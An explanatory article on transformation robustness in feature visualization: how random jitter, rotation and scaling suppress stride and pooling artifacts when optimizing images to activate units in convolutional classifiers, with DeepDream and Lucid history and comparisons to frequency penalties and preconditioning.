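# Transformation robustness as a regularizer in feature visualization

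## The noise problem and DeepDream's random shifts

Feature visualization produces pictures of what a chosen part of an image-processing neural network responds to, such as one neuron deep inside an image classifier. In one version, a program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels little by little until the chosen part responds strongly. Without further constraints, the result is usually a different kind of noise that activates the network but looks meaningless to people. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, an extra rule that steers the optimization toward a preferred kind of solution.

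Transformation robustness is one such regularizer. Before each adjustment, the program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The technique began as a few lines of code in DeepDream, Google's 2015 program for making psychedelic pictures. Its name and more general form come from *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), an article in the online journal Distill.

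### Activation maximization

Training a classifier means showing it labelled pictures and gradually changing its internal weights until its answers improve. Activation maximization turns this around: the weights stay fixed and the picture changes. Neural networks are, broadly, differentiable, so a computer can work out for every pixel how fast the chosen activation would rise if that pixel got slightly brighter. Those rates together form the gradient. Moving all the pixels a short way along the gradient raises the activation, and the program repeats the move many times. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives the update as

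x ← x + η · ∂f(x)/∂x

where x is the image, f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and η is the step size. The problem is non-convex, meaning that there can be many separate peaks. Gradient ascent climbs one of them, with no guarantee that it is the highest. The method goes back to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, a technical report from the Université de Montréal.

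The "chosen unit" can be one of several things, such as a neuron or a channel. Most layers in these networks are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across the image and record each filter's response at every position. A channel is the grid of responses from one filter, and a neuron is a single cell of that grid. A neuron objective maximizes the response at one position, so the pattern grows in one patch of the picture. A channel objective maximizes the total response over all positions, which tends to cover the picture in copies of the pattern. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images.

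One can also maximize the score for a whole class, such as "banana". A classifier's last step converts raw scores into probabilities that add up to one, so the easiest way to raise the probability of "banana" is often to lower the scores of the other classes, which does little to make the image look more like a banana. Olah and colleagues got better pictures by maximizing the raw scores instead, though they were not sure that this effect explained the improvement.

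Searching a collection of photographs for those that excite a neuron most is simpler than optimizing an image, but photographs mix the causes of the neuron's response with things that merely accompany them. If a neuron fires at pictures of dogs on grass, we can't tell from the pictures alone whether it responds to the dog or the grass. An optimized image contains only what the gradient put there, which makes the method attractive but also causes its problems.

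### Where the noise comes from

Activation maximization without any constraint produces an image full of fine, pixel-to-pixel patterns. A companion notebook for Lucid, the software library that grew out of this research, reproduces this noise on a 64-by-64-pixel image, with snapshots after 1, 32, 128, 256 and 2,048 steps. Tuning the step size doesn't remove it. According to Olah and colleagues, some of what the neuron actually detects tends to appear after a long run, but the noise still dominates.

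The optimization has worked, since the network does respond strongly to these images. In that respect they resemble adversarial examples, which are pictures altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. An attacker can find such alterations by following the gradient with respect to the pixels, the same calculation used to make these images. Olah and colleagues think the two are closely related, and *Probing the Probes* (2025), a study of how networks represent concepts, reports the same likeness in its own unregularized images.

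Much of the noise seems to come from the network's architecture. Many convolutional layers have a stride above 1, meaning that the filter moves two or more pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which a 2-by-2 filter with the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 moves across a 16-by-16 image two pixels at a time, so each pixel meets exactly one of the four weights. If the objective is the sum of all the outputs, three pixels in every block of four get a gradient of 1 and the fourth gets −1. This produces a regular grid unrelated to the image's content. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would meet all four weights and get the same gradient, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the grid would disappear.

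Real filters usually overlap, which brings in a second source of unevenness. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) studies the problem mainly in networks that generate images. Those networks often use deconvolution, in which each point of a small image contributes to a square of pixels in a larger one. When the width of the square is not a multiple of the stride, more squares cover some pixels than others. With squares three pixels wide and a stride of 2, some pixels are covered by twice as many squares as others in one dimension, and by up to four times as many in two. Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer involves the same operation, run backwards from the layer to the image, so the gradient has the same checkerboard pattern, and some pixels get several times the gradient of their neighbours only because of the uneven overlap.

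Pooling layers add to this. A pooling layer shrinks the grid of responses by summarizing each small window in one number, and max pooling keeps only the largest value. During backpropagation, the gradient goes only to the position that held the maximum. Odena and colleagues saw a less orderly high-frequency pattern alongside the checkerboards and suspected max pooling. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) later tested the idea on ResNet50, a widely used classifier. High-frequency power in the gradient jumped at the max-pooling operations, and the gradients looked clearly different when average pooling replaced them. The study was about explaining single predictions, but feature visualization uses the same kind of gradient.

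There may also be a more general reason for the noise and for why random shifts reduce it. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies high frequencies and that averaging over random perturbations of the input damps them. The result applies only loosely to feature visualization, because these frequencies describe how quickly a network's output changes as its input changes, not how fine the patterns in an image are.

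Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the patterns form. Strides and pooling explain why the gradient favours fine patterns, but they don't by themselves explain why the finished noise activates the neuron so strongly. Cleaning the gradient would be enough if the gradient were the only problem, but if the network is also sensitive to fine patterns that never occur in photographs, something has to keep the optimization away from them.

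### From no constraint to real photographs

Olah and colleagues arrange the possible remedies on a spectrum by how strongly each restricts the image. At the weak end there is no regularization, and the result is more or less an adversarial example. At the strong end, the researcher searches a dataset for real images instead of synthesizing one, which, as described above, makes it hard to tell what causes an activation from what merely accompanies the cause.

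Three families of regularizer lie in between. From weakest to strongest, they are frequency penalties, which directly discourage fine detail; transformation robustness; and learned priors, which use a second model trained on real images to keep the result looking natural. Learned priors give the most photorealistic pictures, but it may be unclear whether a given detail, such as a dog's nose, came from the network under study or from the second model.

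More regularization makes the picture easier to read but also adds the researcher's assumptions. Transformation robustness is a moderate regularizer because it only requires assuming that a real feature should still register when the image moves a little. It requires no assumption about what photographs look like.

### The DeepDream code

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), the Google researchers who popularized these pictures, published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog on 18 June 2015. They described how to start from random noise and adjust it toward what a network classifies as a banana. This worked poorly by itself, they wrote, but it worked once they required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, "such as neighboring pixels needing to be correlated". They described this smoothness constraint but did not at first mention shifting the image.

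The post also showed that such pictures have a practical use. When the team used one network to generate images of dumbbells, the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. The team suggested that the network may never have been shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

On 1 July the same three researchers released their code in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015), and described it as the code they had used for the published images. It includes the random shift, so the shift was probably already in use when the June post went out, although that post does not mention it. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, named after the software that runs the network, lists three "simple tricks" for getting good images: a random jitter (the shift), steps of a normalized size, and working at several scales. It does not explain why the jitter helps.

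By default, the notebook uses GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, and maximizes the overall strength of the activations in one middle layer. This amplifies most strongly whatever the layer already responds to, so a cloud that looks faintly like a bird turns into a bird.

1. The program draws two random whole numbers between −32 and 32 and shifts the image by that many pixels horizontally and vertically. Pixels that fall off one edge come back in at the opposite edge.
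2. It runs the shifted image forward through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. It runs the calculation backward to get the gradient for every pixel.
4. It divides the gradient by its average absolute size, multiplies it by 1.5 and adds it to the image. The average pixel thus changes by 1.5 units on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, whatever the layer.
5. It shifts the image back by the same two numbers and clips any pixel that has left the permitted range.

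The program takes ten such steps at each of four image sizes, which the notebook calls octaves, each 1.4 times as large as the one before. The notebook's example is a photograph of the sky 1,024 pixels wide, and its smallest version is about 373 pixels wide. The program starts with that version, enlarges the detail that the steps have added, adds it to the next larger version of the photograph and repeats the process, so large shapes form first and finer ones form on top of them.

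The random shifts work because DeepDream undoes each one, which keeps the picture in place while the network's sampling grid lands on it differently each time. In the example with the four weights, a pixel that got −1 at one step may well get 1 at the next. Averaged over all four alignments, every pixel gets (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, so the checkerboard disappears. In GoogLeNet, the strides up to the default layer multiply to 16 pixels, so shifts of up to 32 pixels in each direction more than cover every alignment.

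The direct evidence for this is visual. For an article with Odena and Dumoulin, Olah ran DeepDream twice, once with the network at a fixed position and once with a new position at each step. The fixed version had severe artifacts and the moving one had fewer. Olah, Odena and Dumoulin write that jitter cancels "some of the checkerboard artifacts", and they suspect that DeepDream also benefits from optimizing many features and several scales at once. In the acknowledgements, they credit Mike Tyka, one of the three DeepDream authors, with first pointing out the link between jitter and the artifacts, an explanation that came after the technique was already in use.

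### From hiding seams to a named technique

In 2016 Mordvintsev published a second notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, written for Google's machine-learning software. It visualizes single channels as well as whole layers, and it now uses the random shift to prevent seams in large images. Very large images exceed the memory of a graphics processor, so the program cuts the image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and computes the gradient of each tile separately. This would normally leave visible seams at the borders between tiles. The program therefore shifts the whole image by a random amount, up to the width of a tile, before every step and shifts the gradient back afterwards. The borders fall in a different place each time, so the seams blur away.

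Mordvintsev notes in passing that the shifts also improve "the overall image quality". But he finds that the pictures still consist mostly of high frequencies, so later in the notebook he rebalances the gradient. TensorFlow's current official tutorial, *DeepDream*, uses the random shift only in an optional part on tiling, where its stated purpose is to prevent seams. To reduce noise, the tutorial suggests penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels.

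*Feature Visualization* (2017) credits the 2015 DeepDream work with introducing jitter and lists three later projects, by Øygard, Tyka and Mordvintsev, that also used it. If a real feature should survive a small shift, it should also survive a small rotation or a slight change of size, so the article applies all three in sequence at every step. It calls this family of techniques transformation robustness. It reports that even a small amount seems very effective for images, especially when combined with a more general regularizer against high frequencies.

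The article's statement of contributions describes the section on preconditioning, rather than transformation robustness, as likely its main novelty. Preconditioning is a way of rescaling the directions of the optimization. Mordvintsev had found in earlier work that normalizing the frequencies of the gradient radically changed the pictures, and Olah recast this as gradient descent in a different basis. Olah drafted most of the text, and Schubert made several of the diagrams and the appendix that shows every channel of GoogLeNet. All the experiments ran on code by Mordvintsev, which the three refined into Lucid.

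Google released Lucid on 6 March 2018. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced it as a library "building off our work on DeepDream". Lucid's tutorial treats the objective, the transformations and the image representation as separate components, so a user can change one without changing the others. Passing an empty list of transformations turns transformation robustness off. This design made the technique easy to compare with alternatives, but it also made one particular set of transformations a default that people could use without thinking about it.

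Google archived its *deepdream* repository on 22 December 2023. Lucid never moved to TensorFlow 2 and is, by its own description, research code maintained by volunteers. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists it as archived, with the last change in February 2023.

Lucent, a PyTorch version of Lucid, has lasted somewhat better. Its documentation credits Lim Swee Kiat with the adaptation and Tom Lieberum with further development; neither the project nor its code is affiliated with Lucid's makers. The package first appeared in May 2020, and the latest version on piwheels' *torch-lucent* page is 0.1.8, from May 2021. One programmer forked it because it seemed abandoned and no longer ran with current libraries, although Ecosyste.ms records a change to the original as late as March 2025. Researchers still use Lucent. *Probing the Probes*, for example, made its images with Lucent's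 default rotations, rescalings and crops.

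## How optimizing under random transformations works

Instead of raising the activation f(x) for the image x exactly as it stands, a program that uses transformation robustness raises the average activation over slightly altered copies:

maximize E[f(τ(x))]

τ is a random transformation, such as a shift of three pixels to the left followed by a rotation of two degrees, and E is the average over all the transformations the program might draw. An image that excites the unit only in one exact position gets a low score, because most draws move it out of that position.

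### The formula for random shifts

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, wrote DeepDream's random shifts as a formula. They minimize

R_α(x) + R_TV(x) + C · E[ℓ(Φ(jitter(x; τ)), Φ₀)]

The first term keeps the pixels within a normal range of brightness, and the second, total variation, discourages differences between neighbouring pixels. Φ is the part of the network under study, Φ₀ selects the unit to maximize, and C weights the activation relative to the other two terms. For activation maximization, the loss ℓ is the unit's negated activation divided by a constant, so a lower loss means a higher activation.

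They define the shift itself as

jitter(x; τ)(v, u) = x(v + τ₂, u + τ₁)

where v is the row, u is the column, and τ₁ and τ₂ are whole numbers, each equally likely to take any value from 0 to T − 1. The result is a slightly smaller window cut from the image. With T = 17, for example, an image 240 pixels square leaves a window 224 pixels square, which can sit in 17 × 17 = 289 places.

Computing the average exactly would take 289 runs of the network for every step. Mahendran and Vedaldi instead draw one new shift per step, as in stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training networks on random samples. Each draw gives a rough estimate of the average gradient, but the errors average to zero and tend to cancel across steps. Their optimizer carries over nine-tenths of its accumulated movement from one step to the next, so each step reflects roughly the last ten draws.

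They show that jitter brought out larger and crisper structures for the "tree frog" unit of AlexNet, an early image classifier. They also used jitter when reconstructing a photograph from a network's responses to it. There, they switched the jitter off after 300 steps and ran 50 more at a tenth of the learning rate, which made the reconstruction slightly more exact. They skipped this last stage for activation maximization.

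### Carrying the gradient back through the transformation

The network sees the transformed image, but the program has to update the original. Once the program has drawn τ, the transformation is a fixed operation in which every new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. It can therefore be written as a matrix A, with τ(x) = Ax, and the chain rule gives

gradient for x = Aᵀ · (gradient for Ax)

The transposed matrix Aᵀ sends each new pixel's gradient back to the old pixels it came from, with the same weights. For a shift, this means shifting the gradient back. Any part of the image that fell outside the window gets a gradient of zero for this step. In a rotation, each new pixel usually falls between four old ones. With bilinear interpolation, its value is a weighted average of those four, and each of them gets a share of the gradient proportional to its weight.

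DeepDream's code explicitly reversed each shift. Lucid treats the transformation as one more layer in front of the network, so the software automatically carries corrections back through it to the original image. Without this step, the program would add each correction to the wrong place. Yosuke Toda reimplemented this in lucid4keras, an adaptation of Lucid for the Keras library, and described it as unusual because the other visualization techniques Toda knew of stopped the calculation at the transformed image. In the 2017 article, the variables are the strengths of spatial frequencies, so the calculation must also go back through the step that computes the pixels from them.

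### The 2017 recipe

Unless they noted otherwise, Olah and colleagues made the images in *Feature Visualization* with the following operations, in this order, at every step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels on each side, to avoid artifacts at the edges. The border gives the later operations something to move into view other than a hard edge.
2. Jitter it by up to 16 pixels. This changes how the picture lines up with the network's sampling grid.
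3. Scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random, so that the pattern can't depend on one exact size.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees from −5 to 5, so that it can't depend on one exact angle either.
5. Jitter it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop off the padding.

The optimization ran for 2,560 steps with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam is a common optimizer that keeps a running average of recent gradients and adjusts the step size separately for each variable. The running average helps here because, like the momentum in Mahendran and Vedaldi's method, it blends gradients from several random transformations into each update.

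There are 55 combinations of scale and angle, so each comes up about 47 times in 2,560 steps. Including the two shifts creates so many combinations that most never come up. This does little harm, because neighbouring shifts and angles change the image in nearly the same way.

Olah and colleagues don't explain why they jitter twice. One effect of the first jitter is to change which point of the image stays still during the scaling and rotation. If the program only scaled and rotated the image around its center, the center would hardly move and would get much less regularization than the rest.

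Rotation and scaling move pixels near the edge of an image much farther than pixels near the centre, while jitter moves every pixel by the same amount. At the edge of a 224-pixel image, 112 pixels from the centre, a 5-degree rotation moves a pixel by about 9.8 pixels and a 5% change of scale moves it by 5.6. At 10 pixels from the centre, the same operations move it by about 0.9 and 0.5 pixels.

### Why the noise cancels

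The earlier example with four weights showed that averaging over shifts flattens the grid in the gradient. A real preference of the unit has to survive the same averaging. Take a row of four pixels and a layer with a stride of 2 (the numbers are made up for illustration). Suppose that the layer's uneven sampling gives the pixels the gradient

(1.8, 0.2, 1.8, 0.2)

although the unit has no real preference among them. With the image shifted by one pixel and the gradient shifted back, it becomes

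(0.2, 1.8, 0.2, 1.8)

The average of the two is (1, 1, 1, 1), which is flat. Now suppose the unit really does respond to a bright left half, which adds (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) to the gradient. This part is tied to the picture rather than the grid, so it comes back in the same place after every shift. The average becomes (1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps the preference without the alternating pattern.

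Random draws don't alternate perfectly, so some noise remains. The alternating part has a size of 0.8 and a random sign at each step. After 100 equal steps, it typically adds up to about 0.8 × √100 = 8, while the real preference adds up to 0.5 × 100 = 50. Without jitter, the alternating part would have reached 80 and exceeded the real preference.

This problem is worse in some networks. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes the extreme case, a filter one pixel wide with a stride of 2, which is found in the common classifiers ResNet34 and ResNet50. The filter uses only one position in four, so only those positions receive any gradient through the layer. Random shifts change which positions the filter uses, so every position receives gradient at some point during optimization.

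*Walrus* (McCabe, Mukhopadhyay et al., 2025) proves a closely related result for a model that simulates fluids and other physical systems. The model shrinks its input with a strided convolution and later enlarges it with the reverse operation. Sampling only every P-th point makes some fine patterns indistinguishable from coarser ones, an effect called aliasing, which leaves grid-like marks in the output. In the paper's formula, the output at each frequency is the correct term plus P − 1 unwanted terms from other frequencies. If the input is shifted by s before sampling and shifted back afterwards, the correct term stays the same, while the j-th unwanted term rotates by js/P of a full circle. Over a full set of P equally likely shifts, the rotated copies of each unwanted term are spread evenly around the circle and sum to zero.

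McCabe and colleagues point out that the proof leaves out the network's nonlinear parts and the borders of the image. In practice, with just one random shift per prediction step, the median error in long simulations still fell by 54%, and the number of datasets with unstable simulations fell from 10 to 3 out of 19. Computing a gradient through a strided convolution uses the same pair of operations, so the argument should also apply to feature visualization, at least approximately.

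The shifts need to be large enough to cover the stride, which is the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions in a layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi list the accumulated strides for several classifiers. In AlexNet, the stride is 4 pixels after the first layer and 32 after the last pooling layer. A jitter of one or two pixels can therefore break up the finest grid but not the coarser ones from deeper layers.

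#### Patterns tuned to one alignment

Besides cleaning the gradient, jitter changes which images score best. Suppose a noisy pattern scores 10 at one of four alignments with the grid and 0 at the other three, while a picture of a real feature scores 6 at all four. Optimizing without jitter favors the noise, but jitter lowers the noise's average score to 2.5 and leaves the real feature's at 6.

Optimizing under random transformations removes only the misleading patterns that depend on an exact position, size or angle. Others can remain, since attackers can make adversarial examples that still work after the same transformations.

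#### The blur from interpolation

Rotation and scaling also suppress fine detail through interpolation. Suppose a row of pixels alternates between 1 and −1. A new pixel a quarter of the way between two old ones gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, which halves the contrast, and a new pixel halfway between them gets 0. A smooth wave that repeats every 32 pixels loses only about half a percent at the halfway point. The fine pattern therefore reaches the network weakly or not at all in many of the draws, and the backward pass weakens its gradient again. Shifting by whole pixels doesn't cause this blur because it needs no interpolation.

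### Why jitter costs a neuron objective more

A channel objective sums the responses to a pattern over all positions, so a shift mostly moves the response to another position and leaves the total nearly the same. In a network with no strides, pooling or borders, the total would not change at all, and jitter would have no effect on a channel objective. With a channel objective, jitter therefore penalizes almost entirely the dependence on the grid created by strides and pooling, which is what it should penalize.

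A neuron objective measures activation at only one position, by default the centre of the grid in Lucent, and a shift moves the pattern away from it. The two jitters in the 2017 recipe can together move the pattern by up to 24 pixels. That is one and a half positions in a layer where neighbouring neurons are 16 pixels apart. In an earlier layer where they are 4 pixels apart, it is six positions, and the pattern may miss the neuron completely. The result then has to be a compromise, probably a broader or repeated pattern that still activates the neuron after most shifts.

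Rotation and scaling affect a central neuron less than jitter does because they leave the centre almost in place. Jitter's effect is large enough to matter in measurements, so *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reduced jitter, and in some early layers removed it, to get reliable activations from the central neuron.

### The scores in Lucid's tutorial

Lucid's tutorial gives a rough idea of how much activation the transformations cost. It visualizes channel 476 of mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, and prints the score after 512 steps:

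| Transformations | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,420 | |
| Jitter of 2 pixels | 1,853 | −23% |
| Padding, two jitters, strong scaling and rotation | 1,196 | −51% |
| Lucid's defaults | 1,151 | −52% |

If the unconstrained image gets part of its score from patterns tuned to one alignment, we would expect the score to fall under jitter. Even a two-pixel jitter lowers it by almost a quarter, though a person would hardly notice the shift.

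The numbers don't measure the finished pictures on equal terms, though. Lucid's rendering code computes the score from the transformed image but displays the untransformed one. The score for the strong settings is the activation of a shifted, rescaled and rotated copy, from a single random draw at step 512. The untransformed picture may well score higher. A fairer comparison would score all four finished images both untransformed and over many random draws, which the tutorial doesn't do.

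Padding may also lower the score. The line of Lucid's code that Toda quotes in lucid4keras averages a channel's response over all positions instead of summing it. On a grid of fixed size, averaging and summing rank images the same way, but a blank border adds positions with little to respond to, which lowers the average. On a 128-pixel image, a 12-pixel border makes up 29% of the padded area before later steps trim any of it. This could account for some of the drop under the default settings, but not for the drop with the two-pixel jitter, which uses no padding.

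All four scores come from single runs on one channel, so we don't know how much they would vary with another random start. The small gap between 1,196 and 1,151 is probably not meaningful.

Turning the transformations off can also make a run fail. Lucent's documentation describes an attempt on a similar channel that didn't work until the run started from stronger random noise. It notes that a run sometimes ends in a plain grey image, especially without transformations, and suggests that the optimizer can't find a better image nearby. Random transformations may help because they change the gradient from step to step.

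### Default settings and how strong to make them

Users of these libraries often get the default transformations without choosing them. Lucent publishes its default values, and Lucid's are probably the same, since Lucent's developers say they "merely adapted" the Lucid code for PyTorch. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), which used Lucid's defaults for its larger classifiers, lists the same kinds of operation: padding, jittering, rotation and scaling.

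| | *Feature Visualization* | Lucid notebook on noise | Lucid tutorial, strongest example | Lucent defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 16 pixels | 2 pixels | 16 pixels | 12 pixels, grey |
| First jitter | 16 pixels | 1 pixel | 8 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Scale | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.91 to 1.10 | 0.80 to 1.19 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| Rotation | −5° to 5° | −5° to 5° | −10° to 9° | −10° to 10° |
| Second jitter | 8 pixels | none | 2 pixels | 4 pixels |
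| Steps | 2,560 | 2,048 | 512 | 512 |

Compared with the 2017 recipe, the defaults shift the image half as far but allow twice the rotation and twice the change of scale. The ranges make the rotation look stronger than it usually is. Lucent's list of angles contains five extra zeros, so 6 draws in 26 don't rotate the image. In the tutorial's strongest example, more than two-thirds of the draws fall between −2 and 1 degrees. Large rotations are common enough to penalize a pattern that works at only one angle, but in most steps the network receives a nearly upright image.

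A convolutional network has built-in tolerance for shifts but not for rotation. A unit that detects a curve at one angle will respond less when the curve turns. Strong rotation therefore penalizes real features along with noise, as does strong scaling.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), a study of image-generating diffusion models, compared four strengths of random transformation, including none. The mildest nonzero setting used a jitter of 1 pixel, 5 degrees of rotation and a scale factor of 1.1, matching Lucid's notebook on noise. The strongest used 16 pixels, 45 degrees and a factor of 1.8. For ordinary channels, the mild setting gave the best picture in most comparisons, and the study adopted it as the default. But the strong setting worked better for one feature, extracted with a second network that separates mixed activations. It turned a muddy, crowd-like picture into a clear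 cable-like structure that matched the real images that activated the feature.

Many researchers reuse the general recipe with different numbers. *SALVE* (2025), for instance, uses 16 pixels of grey padding, a jitter of 8 pixels, random scaling and rotation, and a final crop. It also penalizes total variation and large pixel values.

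## Comparison with frequency penalties and preconditioning

Transformation robustness acts on noise only indirectly, while the two main alternatives act directly on fine detail. A frequency penalty lowers the score of any image that contains a lot of fine detail. Preconditioning does not change the score but makes fine detail build up more slowly.

An image can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low-frequency waves, which repeat only every hundred pixels or so, carry the large shapes, and the highest-frequency waves alternate from each pixel to the next. The noise consists mostly of high-frequency waves, but sharp edges need them too, which is a problem for both frequency penalties and preconditioning.

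### Frequency penalties

Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi use the form

R(x) = 1/(HWV^β) · Σ [(x(v, u+1) − x(v, u))² + (x(v+1, u) − x(v, u))²]^(β/2)

where the sum runs over every pixel and color channel of an image H pixels high and W pixels wide. V is a typical difference between neighbours, so a reasonable picture gets a penalty of around 1.

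The exponent β determines how heavily the penalty falls on a sharp edge relative to a gradual one. Suppose the brightness along a row rises from 0 to 1. With β = 1, the penalty is 1 for a single jump and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for four steps of 0.25, so softening the edge doesn't reduce it. With β = 2, the penalty for the jump is still 1, but the penalty for the four steps is only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which pushes the optimization toward blurring.

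That seems to favor β = 1, but Mahendran and Vedaldi found that it left isolated spikes in their reconstructions. If the penalty is no higher for sharp changes than for gradual ones, the image with the lowest penalty has its changes concentrated at the outlines of tiny spots. Raising the exponent β to 1.5 or 2 removed the spikes but made the image blurrier. Mahendran and Vedaldi chose 2 as their standard setting.

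The penalty is much larger for noise than for an edge under either exponent. A row of 100 pixels that alternates between 0 and 1 contains 99 jumps, while an edge contains one. But a faint edge may still raise the activation by less than it adds to the penalty.

The other common penalty is to blur the image slightly after every step. *Feature Visualization* describes this as equivalent to an L2 penalty (a penalty on squared size) with a different weight for each frequency. For a wave of amplitude a and a penalty of ½λa², one step of size η against the penalty turns a into (1 − ηλ)a. A blur also multiplies the amplitude by a fixed factor m, so it has the same effect as a penalty with λ = (1 − m)/η.

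For a Gaussian blur of width σ, the factor is m = exp(−σ²ω²/2), where ω is the wave's frequency. At low frequencies this makes λ roughly proportional to ω², so the penalty closely resembles total variation with β = 2, which has the same property. A blur with σ = 1 pixel keeps about 98% of a wave that repeats every 32 pixels and about 1% of a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel.

Blurring at every step also removes real edges. In *Peeking inside Convnets*, Øygard (2016) gradually narrowed the blur during the run so that large shapes formed first and sharper detail could follow. In *Class visualization with bilateral filters*, Tyka (2016) replaced the Gaussian blur with a filter that preserves edges. A bilateral filter averages each pixel with its neighbours but gives little weight to neighbours of a very different brightness. On the dark side of an edge, it therefore averages mostly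 dark pixels, so the edge stays sharp.

Tyka used the bilateral filter to visualize GoogLeNet classes such as "tarantula" and "artichoke". Olah and colleagues consider it only a slight improvement on blurring. One likely reason is that the filter detects edges only by their contrast, so it also preserves high-contrast noise.

### Preconditioning

Blurring the image removes some of its existing fine detail at every step, whereas blurring the gradient only weakens the fine detail that each step adds. Fine detail can therefore still accumulate under a gradient blur if the gradient keeps adding it.

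*Feature Visualization* credits a 2015 project by Øygard with introducing gradient blurring. That attribution is a little unclear, because Øygard's 2016 post describes blurring between steps and equates it with a smoothness prior, which sounds like blurring the image rather than the gradient. Tyka also credits Øygard and Kyle McDonald with early use of blurs as image regularizers.

In *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, Mordvintsev strengthened the low frequencies of the gradient instead of smoothing the image, because smoothing holds the high frequencies back until the low ones catch up, which takes many steps. He did this with a Laplacian pyramid, a standard way of splitting an image into bands of coarser and finer detail.

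The program blurs the gradient with a 5-by-5 filter and halves its size. It enlarges the small version and subtracts it from the original, which leaves only the finest detail. Four rounds of this produce four bands and a coarse remainder. The program divides each of the five by its own root-mean-square value and adds them back together, so a weak coarse band has about as much influence as a strong fine one. Ten steps at each of three image sizes were enough for a smooth picture. The code still shifts the image randomly before each step, so these pictures don't show the effect of normalization alone.

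#### Changing the variables

Olah and colleagues obtained a similar effect by changing the variables the program optimizes, which don't have to be pixels. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, a later Distill article, explains that gradient descent works with any set of parameters as long as the mapping from parameters to image is differentiable.

Suppose the image is x = Az, where z holds the new variables and the matrix A turns them into pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is Aᵀ∇f(x), so a step of size η gives

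z ← z + ηAᵀ∇f(x)

Multiplying both sides by A shows what happens to the image:

x ← x + ηAAᵀ∇f(x)

An ordinary pixel step adds η∇f(x), while the preconditioned step adds ηAAᵀ∇f(x). The matrix AAᵀ changes the direction of the step and how fast the image moves in each direction. If A is invertible, AAᵀ∇f(x) is zero only where ∇f(x) is zero, so preconditioning changes the path of the optimization without moving the peaks of f. A frequency penalty and transformation robustness both change the function being optimized, which moves its peaks.

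In the Fourier parameterization, z holds the strengths of the waves, and A multiplies each strength by a weight w before adding the waves up. AAᵀ therefore multiplies each wave's part of the gradient by w². Olah and colleagues choose the weights so that all frequencies have equal energy. In photographs, a wave's strength is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency, so w falls in about the same way. Under plain gradient ascent, a wave with 16 times the frequency would grow 256 times more slowly. Adam evens out step sizes across variables, so in practice the ratio is probably closer to 16.

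The waves are a natural choice because neighboring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, in much the same way everywhere in the picture. Rewriting the picture as waves removes correlations of this kind. But a pixel with a lot of red usually has a lot of green and blue too, and the waves don't remove that correlation. Olah and colleagues measured the color correlations in the training images and used a Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, to define three uncorrelated color variables.

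"Feature Visualization" leaves open whether preconditioning also regularizes. With ordinary gradient ascent, the image kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it was heading toward a similar image, but very slowly. But with all other regularizers off, the preconditioner still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. Both observations could be true, because the function has many peaks and a different path can lead to a different one. Stopping after a few thousand steps also matters, because the image may have barely changed along the slow directions by then.

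### An idealized example

Three numbers are enough to show how the methods differ. Let s₁ be the strength of a smooth shape in the image, s₂ the strength of a real edge, and s₃ the strength of an artifact tied to the network's stride. The program maximizes

c·s − ½|s|², with c = (1, 1, 2)

so the network responds twice as strongly to the artifact as to either real feature. The second term keeps the strengths finite. This is an illustration with invented numbers, not a model of a real network.

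| Method | Smooth shape | Real edge | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularizer | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Extra penalty of (3/2)s² on each of the last two | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Transformations that cancel the artifact | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Preconditioning, at time 3 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Preconditioning, in the end | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the extra penalty, the edge's part of the score becomes s₂ − 2s₂², which peaks at s₂ = 0.25, and the artifact's becomes 2s₃ − 2s₃², which peaks at s₃ = 0.5. Averaging over transformations changes the artifact's coefficient from 2 to 0, because the artifact's gradient cancels across alignments with the grid. Preconditioning slows the edge and the artifact tenfold. Each strength follows c(1 − e^(−rt)), where c is its final value and r is 1 for the smooth shape and 0.1 for the other two.

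At time 3, preconditioning gives almost the same image as the penalty. We couldn't tell from the images alone that the penalized run had finished and the preconditioned run would eventually bring back the whole artifact. In both images, the artifact is still twice as strong as the edge, because these methods distinguish patterns only by frequency, and the artifact and the edge have the same frequency here. Transformations separate the artifact from the edge because only the artifact depends on the grid.

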